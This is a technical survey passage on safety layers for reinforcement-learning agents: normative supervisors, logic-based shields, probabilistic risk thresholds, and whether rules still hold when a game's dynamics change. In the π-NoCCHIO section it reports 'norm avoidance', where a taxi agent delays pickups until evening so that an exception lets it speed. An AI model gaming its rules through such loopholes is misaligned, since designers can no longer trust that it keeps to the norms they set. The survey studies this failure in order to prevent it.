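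A compulsory rule stays in force even when it does not fit the new environment. If it forbids a useful action, the agent cannot try the action and find out that it is useful, and if it allows a dangerous one, the agent has to learn about the danger by taking it. An acceleration rule that does not fit wastes some time, but its effect fades and the agent can then learn better behaviour. Compulsory rules therefore need more checking before an engineer reuses them.

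Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm for agents with both kinds of rule, in which an acceleration rule may choose only among actions that the safety rules allow. They tested the two kinds separately. If two rules allow no action in common, the layer ignores the whole set. This can happen when the agent is in most danger. If one car is above the agent and another is below, one rule may allow only "down" and the other only "up", and the layer then allows both moves.

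### Norms with exceptions and priorities

The normative supervisor, which Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced in 2021, can handle exceptions and conflicts of this kind. Its rules are norms (obligations, prohibitions and permissions), and it applies defeasible deontic logic to them. Deontic logic deals with what someone must, may or must not do. "Defeasible" means that one rule can override the conclusion that would normally follow from another.

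*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example that drivers must not proceed at a red light but may turn right at one if it is safe. To treat the permission as an exception to the prohibition, a program also needs a statement that turning right counts as proceeding. It needs a definition of safety too, for example that moving within 1 metre of another object counts as unsafe. Statements of the form "A counts as B" link the words in a norm to events that a detector can recognise.

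At each step, a detector supplies facts about the state. The supervisor adds the norms, and a theorem prover works out which actions they forbid. The agent then takes the permitted action with the highest value, whereas safe ε-greedy picks a replacement at random. If the norms forbid every action, the supervisor scores each action by how much of the norm set it violates and recommends the one that violates least. The supervisor needs no model of the environment's dynamics.

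In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), the supervisor is a separate module around an agent that has already learned to play, so it can work with new norms without changing the agent's policy.

The test game was Pac-Man with restrictions on eating ghosts. After Pac-Man eats a large pellet, the ghosts become scared and he can eat them for points. "Vegan" Pac-Man may not eat any ghost, while "vegetarian" Pac-Man may eat the orange one but not the blue one. Neufeld obtained the vegan behaviour from a more abstract norm, that Pac-Man must be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a ghost counts as eating a person. Following this norm protects the ghosts but lowers Pac-Man's score, so it conflicts with the agent's reward in a way that the Freeway rules do not.

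### Results in two mazes

Neufeld compared an ordinary Q-learning agent with a norm-trained agent, which was penalised during training whenever the prover found its action forbidden. Both agents played with and without the supervisor, for 1,000 games each. The small maze measured 5 by 3 cells and had one ghost, and the larger maze had two ghosts. For the larger maze, the last column gives the total for ghosts of both colours.

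| Maze and agent | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Small, ordinary | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Small, norm-trained | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Small, norm-trained | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |
| Larger, ordinary | No | 90.8% | 1546 | 1.669 |
| Larger, ordinary | Yes | 91.1% | 1216 | 0.043 |
| Larger, norm-trained | No | 91.9% | 1228 | 0.034 |
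| Larger, norm-trained | Yes | 90.4% | 1204 | 0.021 |

In the small maze, the supervisor stopped the ordinary agent from eating ghosts, but the agent won about a third fewer games. It had learned to play without the norm, so it had no good plan for when the supervisor blocked its move. Neufeld compares the agent to a self-driving car that discovers only at the gate that a road is private and has to turn back. The norm-trained agent had learned to plan around the prohibition, and it won more games with the supervisor than without it.

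The two mazes also provide a small test of whether rules carry over. Neufeld used the same norms in both and added only one statement for the larger maze, that eating the orange ghost counts as eating a person. But the ordinary agent with a supervisor ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games in the larger maze, compared with none in the smaller one. Neufeld's explanation is that two scared ghosts can trap Pac-Man between them and force him to eat one, which cannot happen with a single ghost. The larger maze also required a different method of estimating returns, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the second ghost.

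In the larger maze, one agent that gave the norms strict priority over the score was perfectly safe but useless, because it learned to stay where it started, where it could not eat a ghost.

### What exceptions add when the game changes

In a plain list of forbidden combinations, an exception has to be written into every rule it affects. To let Ms. Pac-Man eat scared ghosts, for example, an author has to add "and the ghost is not edible" to each rule about ghosts. In defeasible deontic logic, the author can keep the general prohibition and add one permission that overrides it.

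Neufeld tested this by adding permission to eat the blue ghost. In the larger maze, the ordinary agent with a supervisor then ate 0.83 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. It needed no retraining, because the supervisor just stopped blocking those moves. For an agent trained on the norms, however, changing a norm can also require changing the agent's inputs. The norm-trained agent was trained with the new permission but still avoided both ghosts. Its inputs included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colours, so it could not learn to treat them differently. After Neufeld gave it separate inputs for the two colours, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game and 0.02 orange ones.

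Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, built another version of the supervisor, in which each norm has a priority. They tested it on a third diet:

- Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost.
- He must not eat the orange ghost unless he has already eaten a ghost.
- After eating a ghost, he must stop for one move.

These norms can conflict, for example when stopping after eating would put Pac-Man in contact with the blue ghost. Hatschka and colleagues gave the first norm the highest priority. Across 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate an average of 0.002 blue ghosts and 0.043 orange ghosts per game and won 89.9 percent of the games.

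Priorities also affect how often the agent succeeds at its task. With the vegetarian norms, the original supervisor let Pac-Man eat about 10 blue ghosts in 1,000 games, and the new version reduced this to 1. The share of games won also fell, from 94 to 90.6 percent. Hatschka and colleagues say this is probably because their Pac-Man loses a game rather than eat a ghost. An engineer who moves such norms to another game would have to decide whether the same priorities make sense there.

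The logic determines which norm applies, but not which moves would break it. "Do not eat the ghost" is an outcome rule, and Hatschka and colleagues had to turn it into action rules by hand. Pac-Man and the ghosts each move at most one cell per step, so Pac-Man can eat a ghost on the next move only if they are at most two cells apart, counted along the rows and columns of the maze. The researchers listed the possible relative positions and banned the moves that could lead to contact, including standing still when a ghost could walk into Pac-Man.

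If a scared ghost could move two cells per step, contact would be possible from three cells away and the bans would miss some cases, though the norm, its exceptions and its priorities would still be correct. Hatschka and colleagues note that even simple obligations can need many of these constraints, and they propose separate software to work out which actions would fulfil an obligation.

Exceptions save work when a new game changes what is allowed, but not when it changes how things move. The author also has to foresee which exceptions are needed. If nobody adds the permission to eat scared ghosts, the layer is too restrictive. Keeping an exception that no longer applies is more dangerous. If an engineer copied the permission into a game where scared ghosts could still kill, the supervisor would let the agent walk into them.

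### Learning to follow norms

A supervisor that checks only the next action can also permit one that later leads to an unavoidable violation. Alcaraz (2026) raises this objection in the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* and presents a successor called π-NoCCHIO, which judges the result of an action after the agent has taken it. The agent learns to predict future violations as well as future reward. Among the actions with the fewest expected violations, it then picks the one with the highest expected reward.

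π-NoCCHIO handles exceptions through arguments from several interested parties. In one example, a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's argument "the vehicle is a taxi" defeats the norm, so a taxi may stop to pick up a passenger. The police's argument "there is a parking spot nearby" defeats the taxi company's argument, and the norm applies again.

Alcaraz tested the system on taxi routes in small grid worlds, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After 2 million training steps, the agent scored 77 points out of a theoretical maximum of 79 in the first grid without violating a norm.

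In a second version, the agent lost no points for waiting without a passenger. It again reached the maximum reward without breaking a norm, but this time it waited until evening to pick up its passenger. The norms allowed a taxi that was running late to exceed the speed limit, and any taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late. Alcaraz calls this behaviour norm avoidance. The exception did not lead to it in the first version, where the agent lost points for waiting. An exception that is harmless in one environment can therefore become a loophole in another, even if only the reward has changed.

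The system also lacks two advantages of the original supervisor. It blocks no actions during training, so the agent has to violate norms to learn about them. After training, an operator can switch some norms on or off if the agent has practised with such changes, but Alcaraz notes that the agent cannot follow a new or rewritten norm. If a new game needs different norms, the agent has to train again and break them while it learns.

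## Shields computed from a rule and a model of the dynamics

The action rules for Freeway and Pac-Man check one step ahead, and people worked out by hand which moves to forbid. To build a shield, a program instead uses the outcome rule and a model of the dynamics to find every action after which the forbidden outcome could become unavoidable, even if it would happen many steps later.

### Outcome rules in temporal logic

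Alshiekh and colleagues express outcome rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Two operators are enough for many safety rules. G means "always" (now and at every later step), and X means "next" (one step from now). "Never in lava" becomes G ¬lava, where ¬ means "not". The valve of their water tank must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens, and that rule needs both operators:

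G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

Each step lasts one second. Whenever the valve opens, the formula requires it to be open for at least three consecutive steps.

The method works only for safety properties, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after a finite number of steps. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone. "Reach the target within 30 minutes" is a safety property because after 30 minutes it is clear whether the drone has failed, but "reach the target eventually" is not, because a late drone may still arrive.

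A program translates the formula into a safety automaton, a simple machine that changes state at each step depending on the agent's action and the detector's report. The agent obeys the rule as long as the automaton stays in its safe states. For "never in lava", the automaton needs only two states, "no lava so far" and "violated". In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, a robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The automaton for this rule has to count, so it needs separate states for zero, one and two steps on a bomb, and another for a violation. Whether the robot may stay where it is depends on both its position and the automaton's state.

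### The game against the environment

The shield also needs an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues also write as an automaton. It lists what the detector may report after each action, without probabilities. It must be conservative, meaning that anything that can happen in the real environment must also be possible in the abstraction. For the water tank, upper and lower limits on the flow are enough. The designer doesn't need to know the exact flow, or how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent is meant to learn.

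The program combines the two automata into a safety game between the agent and the environment. In each turn, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent wins if it never breaks the rule. Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst case. The game for the water tank has 602 states.

Könighofer and colleagues describe how to solve such a game backwards. The program starts with the set of unsafe states. It adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, and repeats this until there are no more to add. The remaining states form the winning region, where the agent can stay safe forever. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results lie in the winning region. Solving the game takes time proportional to its size.

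An example is a corridor of five cells with lava in cell 5. The agent can go left or right, and going left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Cells 3 and 4 are ice, where the agent slides one cell to the right whichever action it takes. The rule is G ¬lava.

1. The set of unsafe states contains only cell 5.
2. In cell 4, both actions lead to cell 5, so the program adds cell 4.
3. In cell 3, both actions lead to cell 4, so it adds cell 3.
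4. In cell 2, "right" leads to cell 3, but "left" leads to cell 1, which is not in the set. The program leaves cell 2 out and stops.

The winning region consists of cells 1 and 2, and the shield forbids "right" in cell 2. If ordinary floor replaces the ice, "left" becomes a way out of cells 3 and 4, and the same procedure gives a different result.

| Cell | Safe actions with ice in cells 3 and 4 | Safe actions with floor in cells 3 and 4 |
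|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, right | left, right |
| 2 | left | left, right |
| 3 | none | left, right |
| 4 | none | left |

Both corridors use the same rule, automaton and solving procedure. Their abstractions differ only in the entries for cells 3 and 4, so the forbidden move shifts from cell 2 to cell 4.

An engineer who doesn't know whether the cells are frozen can write an abstraction in which the agent may or may not slide. Because the shield computation treats the environment as an opponent, it assumes the agent will always slide, and the resulting shield is the same as the one for ice. This shield is sound in both corridors, but on ordinary floor it unnecessarily keeps the agent out of cells 3 and 4.

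Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield enforces its rule in every environment covered by the abstraction it was computed from. A finished shield therefore still enforces its rule in a new environment as long as the old abstraction covers that environment. They also prove that no other shield can enforce the rule in all of these environments while blocking less. For every action the shield blocks, they construct an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which the action would create a risk that no later action could remove.

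If the abstraction does not cover the new environment, the shield can stop working. Suppose an engineer installs the shield for ordinary floor in the icy corridor. The agent reaches cell 3 and chooses "left", but the detector reports cell 4, which the abstraction rules out. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the agent wins the game as soon as an observation contradicts the abstraction, because the shield only has to work where the abstraction is correct. From then on, the shield blocks nothing. An engineer could use the contradiction to trigger an alarm, since it proves the abstraction is wrong.

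### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from (a pre-shield) or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe (a post-shield). In cell 2 of the icy corridor, a pre-shield would list only "left", while a post-shield would replace "right" with "left" if the agent chose "right".

With a pre-shield, the agent still chooses among the safe actions, but its learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. Some algorithms, including DQN and PPO, have versions that accept one. A post-shield works with any agent, even one that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

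But post-shields can distort learning. If the agent proposes "right", the shield carries out "left", and the agent credits the resulting reward to "right", it learns something false about "right". Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the shield carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to treat the rejected proposal. The agent can record a penalty for it and so learn to avoid the action without trying it. Or it can record the reward of the replacement, but then it may keep proposing the unsafe action indefinitely. Either way, the shield must stay in place after training, because the trained agent may still propose unsafe actions.

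The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield selects the first safe one. In a 15-by-9 grid world with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for unsafe proposals found the best path.

Alshiekh and colleagues' program took at most about two seconds to compute each shield for their grid worlds, a simulated car and the water tank. The car drove around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area. The only input to its shield was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

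They also tested a shield in Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine picks up divers. The rule required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, but prohibited surfacing while it had plenty of oxygen and no divers. The shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers from the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console. The shield prevented all violations and left the agent's performance unchanged. An abstraction can therefore be far smaller than the game if the rule depends on only a few quantities.

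### Shields that accept some risk

A shield with an absolute guarantee leaves the agent no safe action if every route to the target carries some risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that keep the probabilities in the model and enforce safety with high probability rather than with certainty. The paper reports that agents with these shields needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn in Pac-Man and in a task with service robots.

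In the usual form of a probabilistic shield, the risk of taking action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V_{h−1}(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, T gives the probability of each, and h is the horizon. V_k(s′) is the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from s′. The program first sets V₀ to 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. It then finds V₁, V₂ and so on, each time using the least risky action in every state. The shield allows an action if its risk is at or below a threshold.

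If no action meets the threshold, the shield needs a fallback. It can allow only the least risky action, or carry out a fixed one, such as braking or landing. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows every action whose safety is within a set margin of the best available.

The choice of horizon can change whether a shield allows an action. Suppose that an agent has to walk ten steps along a ledge, with a 10 percent chance of slipping into lava at each step and no way off before the end. Its risk of ending in lava is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. With a threshold of 0.3, a shield with a horizon of ten steps would stop the agent from starting. A shield with a horizon of three steps would let it start, because it calculates a risk of only 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. An unlimited horizon can make a shield too strict, because in a task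 that never ends even a tiny unavoidable risk per step eventually adds up to near certainty.

The threshold does not limit the total risk of a run. Suppose that the agent can step off the ledge safely at any point. The shield calculates the risk of each step as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, so the calculated risk is always 10 percent. With a threshold of 0.1, the shield allows all ten steps, and the total risk is again 65 percent. On a ledge of three steps, the same threshold allows a total risk of 27 percent. An engineer who copies a threshold to an environment with longer episodes may therefore accept far more accidents, even if the model is correct.

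Könighofer and colleagues discuss this weakness with a similar example and accept it. The alternative is to restrict the agent for risks it has already taken, even when nothing went wrong, which they consider conservative and hard to compute.

Heck, Macák and colleagues proved that no shield can guarantee both safety and full permissiveness once some risk is acceptable. They propose an "optimistic" shield that keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken and limits that total. With a limit of 0.3 on the ledge, the first step adds 0.1. The second adds 0.09, because the agent has only a 90 percent chance of getting that far, and the third adds 0.081. A fourth step would raise the total from 0.271 to 0.344, so the shield makes the agent step off.

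The optimistic shield assumes, sometimes wrongly, that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the other states it could have reached by chance. In the example of two rooms with one fatal action each and a limit of 0.5, the shield allows the fatal action in whichever room the agent enters, so an agent that would take it in both rooms is certain to die. Heck and colleagues also describe a "pessimistic" shield, which assumes the worst about the other room and blocks both fatal actions. It keeps every policy within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed only the actions that a shield with an absolute guarantee would allow.

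Their third design starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then adds choices from a record of the agent's behaviour, one at a time, and keeps each addition only if the total risk stays within the limit. This shield is always safe and gradually becomes more permissive, but it can need a large record.

*RECREG* (2026) gives each step a risk budget. If the budgets add up to at most ε, and a backup policy is safe enough from the start, the whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.2, the budgets could be 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which would allow only one step on the ledge. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds safety information to each state to guarantee a limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state throughout learning, but it requires known dynamics for everything that affects safety.

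### Drones, slippery tiles and a patrolling opponent

Könighofer and colleagues tested three thresholds on a simulated drone that had to deliver a package without hitting a building. In each cell of the grid, the wind had a 5 percent chance of pushing the drone off course, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest and narrowest path. Thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 let it fly between the buildings but kept it slightly further from the walls. A threshold of zero forced it into a long detour, which lowered its final reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations, but the agents with nonzero thresholds learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of zero.

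These experiments require somebody to write a model. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer automate that step for MiniGridSafe, their collection of small grid worlds. A designer can add slippery tiles, "sticky" actions that sometimes repeat, and other moving characters. One program exports the model in PRISM, a language for describing systems that involve chance. A second program calculates the risk of each action in each state and stores the results, so the user can change the risk threshold without repeating the calculation.

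Pranger and Könighofer ran two tests. In the first, the agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava and had a 10 percent chance of slipping in the direction of a tile's slope. They trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and without a shield, and averaged five runs of each. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early on with only a few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

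In the second test, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent on a fixed patrol route. The threshold was zero. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept away from the opponent, whereas the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it effectively. The shield's model allows for any move the opponent can make, not just those on its route, so the guarantee should also hold for a different route through the same grid. It would not hold for an opponent that moved two cells at a time.

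The software lists every state of the model, which restricts it to small environments. Outside MiniGridSafe, the user also has to write the PRISM model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states.

### Looking ahead in the emulator

Most Atari games have no written model, and their dynamics are hidden inside the emulator, so Giacobbe and colleagues use the emulator to look ahead. Before each action, their bounded-prescience shield simulates what the agent would do over the next H steps. If the detector finds no unsafe state, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the shield returns to the present state and tries other sequences, giving priority to actions the agent prefers. When it finds a sequence that stays safe for H steps, it carries out the first action of that sequence. If it finds none, it lets the agent take its original action.

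In the worst case, the shield must check nᴴ action sequences, where n is the number of actions and H is the length of each sequence. An Atari game can have up to 18 actions, which gives about 1.9 million sequences for H = 5 and 3.6 trillion for H = 10. The shield usually checks far fewer because the agent's own plan is safe most of the time, and because the shield keeps a record of unsafe sequences from one step to the next.

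Giacobbe and colleagues added a shield that looks five steps ahead (H = 5) to two trained agents, DQN and IQN, and tested them on the same 43 properties. Without retraining, both agents then fully satisfied the shallow properties, which a late correction can still satisfy, such as not overheating the gun in Assault. Looking three steps ahead was enough to prevent violations of all the properties the researchers considered simple. The shield also prevented violations of some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs.

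DQN violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with and without the shield, and IQN violated 21. Looking ahead takes so much computation that the shield cannot look far enough to prevent a miss in Bowling, for example. The shield raised rewards only marginally.

A short horizon fails in the icy corridor. After the agent goes right from cell 2, it takes two more steps to slide into the lava. A shield with H = 2 finds no lava within two steps and allows the move, but from cell 3 the agent can no longer avoid the lava. With ten cells of ice, even H = 10 would be too short. An engineer who moves this kind of shield to a new environment doesn't have to describe the dynamics, but must find out how early the agent needs to act.

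The look-ahead was exact in these tests because nothing in the games was random after the start. If actions were randomly repeated, the shield would also have to check the random variations.

### What an engineer can reuse

In all these designs, a person writes the outcome rule once, and a program recomputes the forbidden actions for each environment. The designs differ in what the engineer has to supply for a new environment.

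| Shield | What stays the same | What a new environment requires | How far it looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety game | Rule and solving procedure | An abstraction and a detector | Without limit |
| MiniGridSafe | Rule, export and risk calculation | A new export and calculation | Without limit, or a chosen number of steps |
| Bounded prescience | Search procedure | An emulator, a detector and a suitable H | H steps |

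Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach. They argue that this need is unavoidable wherever an action's safety depends on the state, because without some model nobody can know which actions to allow. The bounded-prescience shield also depends on a model, since its emulator is a complete model written as a program. Some shields based on logical rules need no complete model, but Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, note that these typically look only one or a few steps ahead.

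The Atari experiment is the broadest test of keeping the rule separate from the model of the dynamics, because it used one search procedure for about 30 different games. An engineer who uses the life counter to detect violations can apply "do not lose a life" to another Atari game just by loading the game into the emulator, although searching five steps ahead may not be enough to save the player there.

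## Why a change of dynamics breaks a rule, and when it does not

An engineer can rerun a shield's calculation for new dynamics, but a finished action rule has no calculation to rerun. Whether the rule still works depends on how the new dynamics differ from the old ones. In a small enough game, we can work out exactly whether it does.

### One rule in two games

Two games use the same track, a row of cells with a hazard somewhere ahead. Both have the outcome rule that the agent must never enter or pass through a hazard cell. In game A, the agent either moves one cell forward or stays where it is. The action rule "do not advance when the next cell is a hazard" is exact in this game, meaning that it prevents every collision and never blocks a safe move.

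In game B, the agent has a speed v and keeps it from one step to the next. At each step it either holds its speed and moves v cells, or brakes, which lowers the speed by 1 before the move. An agent that brakes all the way from speed v travels

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = v(v − 1)/2

cells before it stops, which is 3 cells at speed 3. If it holds its speed for one more step first, it uses up another v cells. Holding is therefore safe only with at least v + v(v − 1)/2 = v(v + 1)/2 free cells ahead, which is 6 at speed 3.

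Suppose the agent is in cell 0 of game B at speed 3, the hazard is in cell 7, and the agent keeps its speed whenever the rule allows.

| Step | With the rule from game A | With the rule from game B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds, moves to cell 3 | Holds, moves to cell 3 |
| 2 | Holds, moves to cell 6 | Brakes, moves to cell 5 |
| 3 | Brakes, moves 2 cells and hits the hazard | Brakes, moves to cell 6 |
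| 4 | | Brakes and stops in cell 6 |

The rule from game A takes effect only in cell 6, where the agent needs three free cells to stop and has none. Its last chance to brake was in cell 3, but the rule did not take effect there because the next cell was still free. If the hazard were in cell 8, the rule would never take effect, because the agent would move from cell 6 to cell 9 and pass through the hazard on the way. A fixed safety margin of a few cells doesn't solve this. At speed 6 the agent needs 21 free cells to hold its speed safely, more than three times as many as at speed 3.

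In the other direction, an engineer might take the rule for speed 3, "advance only if the next six cells are free", from game B to game A. The rule is sound there, since an agent that advances only with six free cells ahead cannot step into a hazard, but it is too restrictive. In a narrow corridor with five free cells, lava at the far end and a door beside the last free cell, the rule prevents the agent from moving towards the door at all.

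If the engineer had kept the speed v as a variable, the rule would have been exact in both games. Game A is the same as game B at speed 1, where v(v + 1)/2 equals 1, so the formula becomes "do not advance when the next cell is a hazard". The fixed distances, "the next cell" and "six cells", each fit only one game.

A detector can also depend on assumptions about movement, as does the 60-pixel wall detector in the simulated car built by Alshiekh and colleagues. The car moves 3 pixels and turns at most 7.5 degrees per step, so its tightest turn has a radius of about 23 pixels, and 60 pixels leave plenty of room. At 9 pixels per step, with the same limit on turning, the radius would be about 69 pixels. A car driving straight at a wall could then no longer turn away after the warning, even though the detector would still measure the distance correctly.

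### Conditions for staying sound

A layer that is sound for its own model of the dynamics is also sound in a new environment if four conditions hold:

- The model allows for every transition that can happen in the new environment. If M(s, a) is the set of next states that the model allows after action a in state s, and T′ is the new transition function, then T′(s′ | s, a) > 0 must imply that s′ is in M(s, a).
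- The detector gives the same labels, so it still reports a hazard exactly where there is one.
- The same actions are available and mean the same thing.
- The agent starts in a state from which the layer can keep it safe.

The last condition is easy to forget. In game B, for example, an agent that starts at speed 3 with two free cells ahead will crash whatever rule it follows. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) includes this condition in its safety theorem.

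The proof goes step by step. The agent starts in the winning region, and the layer allows only actions whose modelled results are all in that region. The real result is one of the modelled results, so the agent is still in the region after its move, and the same argument applies to every later move. The proof also applies to a hand-written rule if its author's assumptions about movement are treated as the model.

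A shield with an absolute guarantee needs a model that includes every transition that can happen, but not how likely each one is. If a drone's chance of drifting in the wind rises from 5 to 50 percent, the shield stays sound because its model already included the drift. A probabilistic shield can fail when only the probabilities change. For example, a shield with a risk threshold of 0.3 and a modeled 10 percent chance of slipping at each step lets the agent onto a three-step ledge with no way off, because the calculated risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If the real chance of slipping is 20 percent, the risk is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent.

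The available actions can change even within one game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), which covers the standard software for Atari experiments, notes that the switches on the original console could add new actions and change the dynamics. Suppose a new version of game B has a "boost" action that raises the speed by 2. A layer with a list of forbidden combinations allows the boost because no entry includes it, while a layer with a list of permitted actions blocks it. If the new version has no brake, neither kind of list can protect an agent that is already moving towards a hazard.

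### Rules that survive without meeting the conditions

These conditions are sufficient for soundness but not necessary. The six-cell rule is sound in game A, even though its model predicts that an agent at speed 3 moves two or three cells per step and the agent in game A moves one or none. The rule remains sound because every difference makes the agent stop sooner than the model predicts. The rule from game B would also remain sound with better brakes that lowered the speed by 2 at each step.

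A rule can also keep working because its safety margin is large enough. At 6 pixels per step, the simulated car would need about 46 pixels to turn away from a wall, which is still less than the 60-pixel warning distance. Or the unexpected transitions may occur only in places that the layer never lets the agent reach, such as a patch of ice on the far side of a lava field.

A change that seems to favour the agent can still break a rule. Suppose the cars in a crossing game move three columns per step, and the rule forbids going up when a car in the next lane is three columns to the left. If the cars slow down to one column per step, a person will find the game easier. But the rule still allows the agent to go up when a car is one column to the left, and that car will now hit it. In the braking games, a lower speed never makes a safe situation unsafe, so an engineer who knows that the new agent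 is slower can reuse the rule without further analysis. In the crossing game, a lower speed can make a safe move unsafe, so the engineer has to check the rule against the new speed.

Some tests are valid for a range of dynamics. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses one as a preliminary check for simulated robots whose mass, friction and other physical properties vary. In its simplest form, the check uses a limit on how much the robot's distance from a hazard can change in one step. If the robot is further from the hazard than this limit, the next step is safe whatever the robot's action or the friction.

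However, the check guarantees safety only for the next step. In game B, an agent at speed 3 with four free cells passes the check because it moves at most three cells. If it then holds its speed, it has one free cell left and needs three. Kwon and colleagues use the check only to decide when to run a fuller check that adapts to the dynamics.

### What a more cautious model costs

An engineer who is unsure about the new dynamics can add more possibilities to the model, as with the corridor that might be icy. Each addition either leaves the set of permitted actions unchanged or shrinks it.

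A small addition to the model can make the outcome rule impossible to satisfy. In the water tank described by Alshiekh and colleagues, an open valve lets in at least 1 litre per second and at most 1 litre per second flows out, so the level cannot fall while the valve is open. If a careful engineer allows for an outflow of 1.5 litres per second, the modelled tank can run dry even with the valve always open. The program that computes the shield then finds no safe states, even if the real outflow never exceeds 1 litre per second.

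With moving obstacles, the layer has to treat more cells as possibly occupied the further ahead it looks. Jin and colleagues consider an obstacle that moves at most one cell per step in a grid. On open ground, it could be in any of 2k² + 2k + 1 cells after k steps, which gives 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three. Their grids have only 36 or 49 cells, so 25 cells is more than half of the grid. If the engineer allowed for two cells per step, the count after three steps would be 85, more than the whole grid contains.

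Randomness has a similar effect on absolute guarantees. If game A repeated the last action a quarter of the time, as Atari games do in some experiments, an agent that advanced once and then tried to stop could keep moving forward. A shield with an absolute guarantee would never let the agent advance in a corridor that ends in a hazard, however long the corridor. A probabilistic shield with a threshold of 0.001 would let it advance with five free cells ahead. The agent would hit the hazard only after five repeats in a row, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, just under 0.001.

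A layer can also make the agent fail its task when the model is accurate and all the conditions for soundness hold. Jin and colleagues trained an agent in an open grid and then put a row of obstacles across the path it had learned. Without a shield, the agent ran into them. With a shield that replaced every unsafe action with "stop", it stayed safe but stood in front of the obstacles indefinitely. The researchers had changed only the layout, not how the agent moved, and had given the shield the positions of the new obstacles.

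The same shield did well in a second grid, where a gate was closed at first and opened at the third step. The agent waited at the gate, went through and took no more steps than necessary. An agent retrained in this grid without a shield needed 35 percent more steps than the optimum. As Jin and colleagues point out, the shield's success depended on when the gate opened. If it had stayed shut until the seventh step or later, the agent should have gone round, but the shield would have kept it waiting.

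The paper's own shield also blocks every unsafe action, but it first simulates how the agent and the shield will interact over the next few steps, then chooses the most promising safe action. With a simulation horizon of one step, the agent reached the goal in both grids and took about 6 percent more steps than the optimum. With a horizon of zero, it looped in the first grid. The obstacles and the outcome rule were the same for both shields, so the choice of replacement action had caused the agent to get stuck.

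### Lava one step away and lava at the end of a jump

In an older experiment, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) compared a game in which falling into lava is locally avoidable with one in which it is not. They trained agents on a limited number of levels and counted how often the agents fell into lava on unseen levels.

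One set of levels used 5-by-5 grids with one lava cell and one goal. After training on 1,000 of these grids, ordinary DQN agents still went into the lava on new ones. Kenton and colleagues tried several remedies, including an ensemble, which averages the estimates of nine separately trained networks. They also tried a blocker, a classifier that learned from the agent's own accidents to recognise actions that lead straight into lava. If the blocker rejected an action, the agent tried its next best one, and the episode ended if no action passed.

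Both remedies reduced the number of catastrophes significantly, even with very few training grids. But with more than 100 training grids, agents with a blocker reached the goal on fewer new grids than plain DQN agents did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker may have been too cautious and rejected safe actions.

The other game was a simplified version of CoinRun, in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin and the only obstacle is lava. The researchers trained PPO agents on 10 to 200 levels and combined five of them in an ensemble. The ensemble did not significantly reduce catastrophes compared with a single agent. The researchers did not try a blocker in CoinRun.

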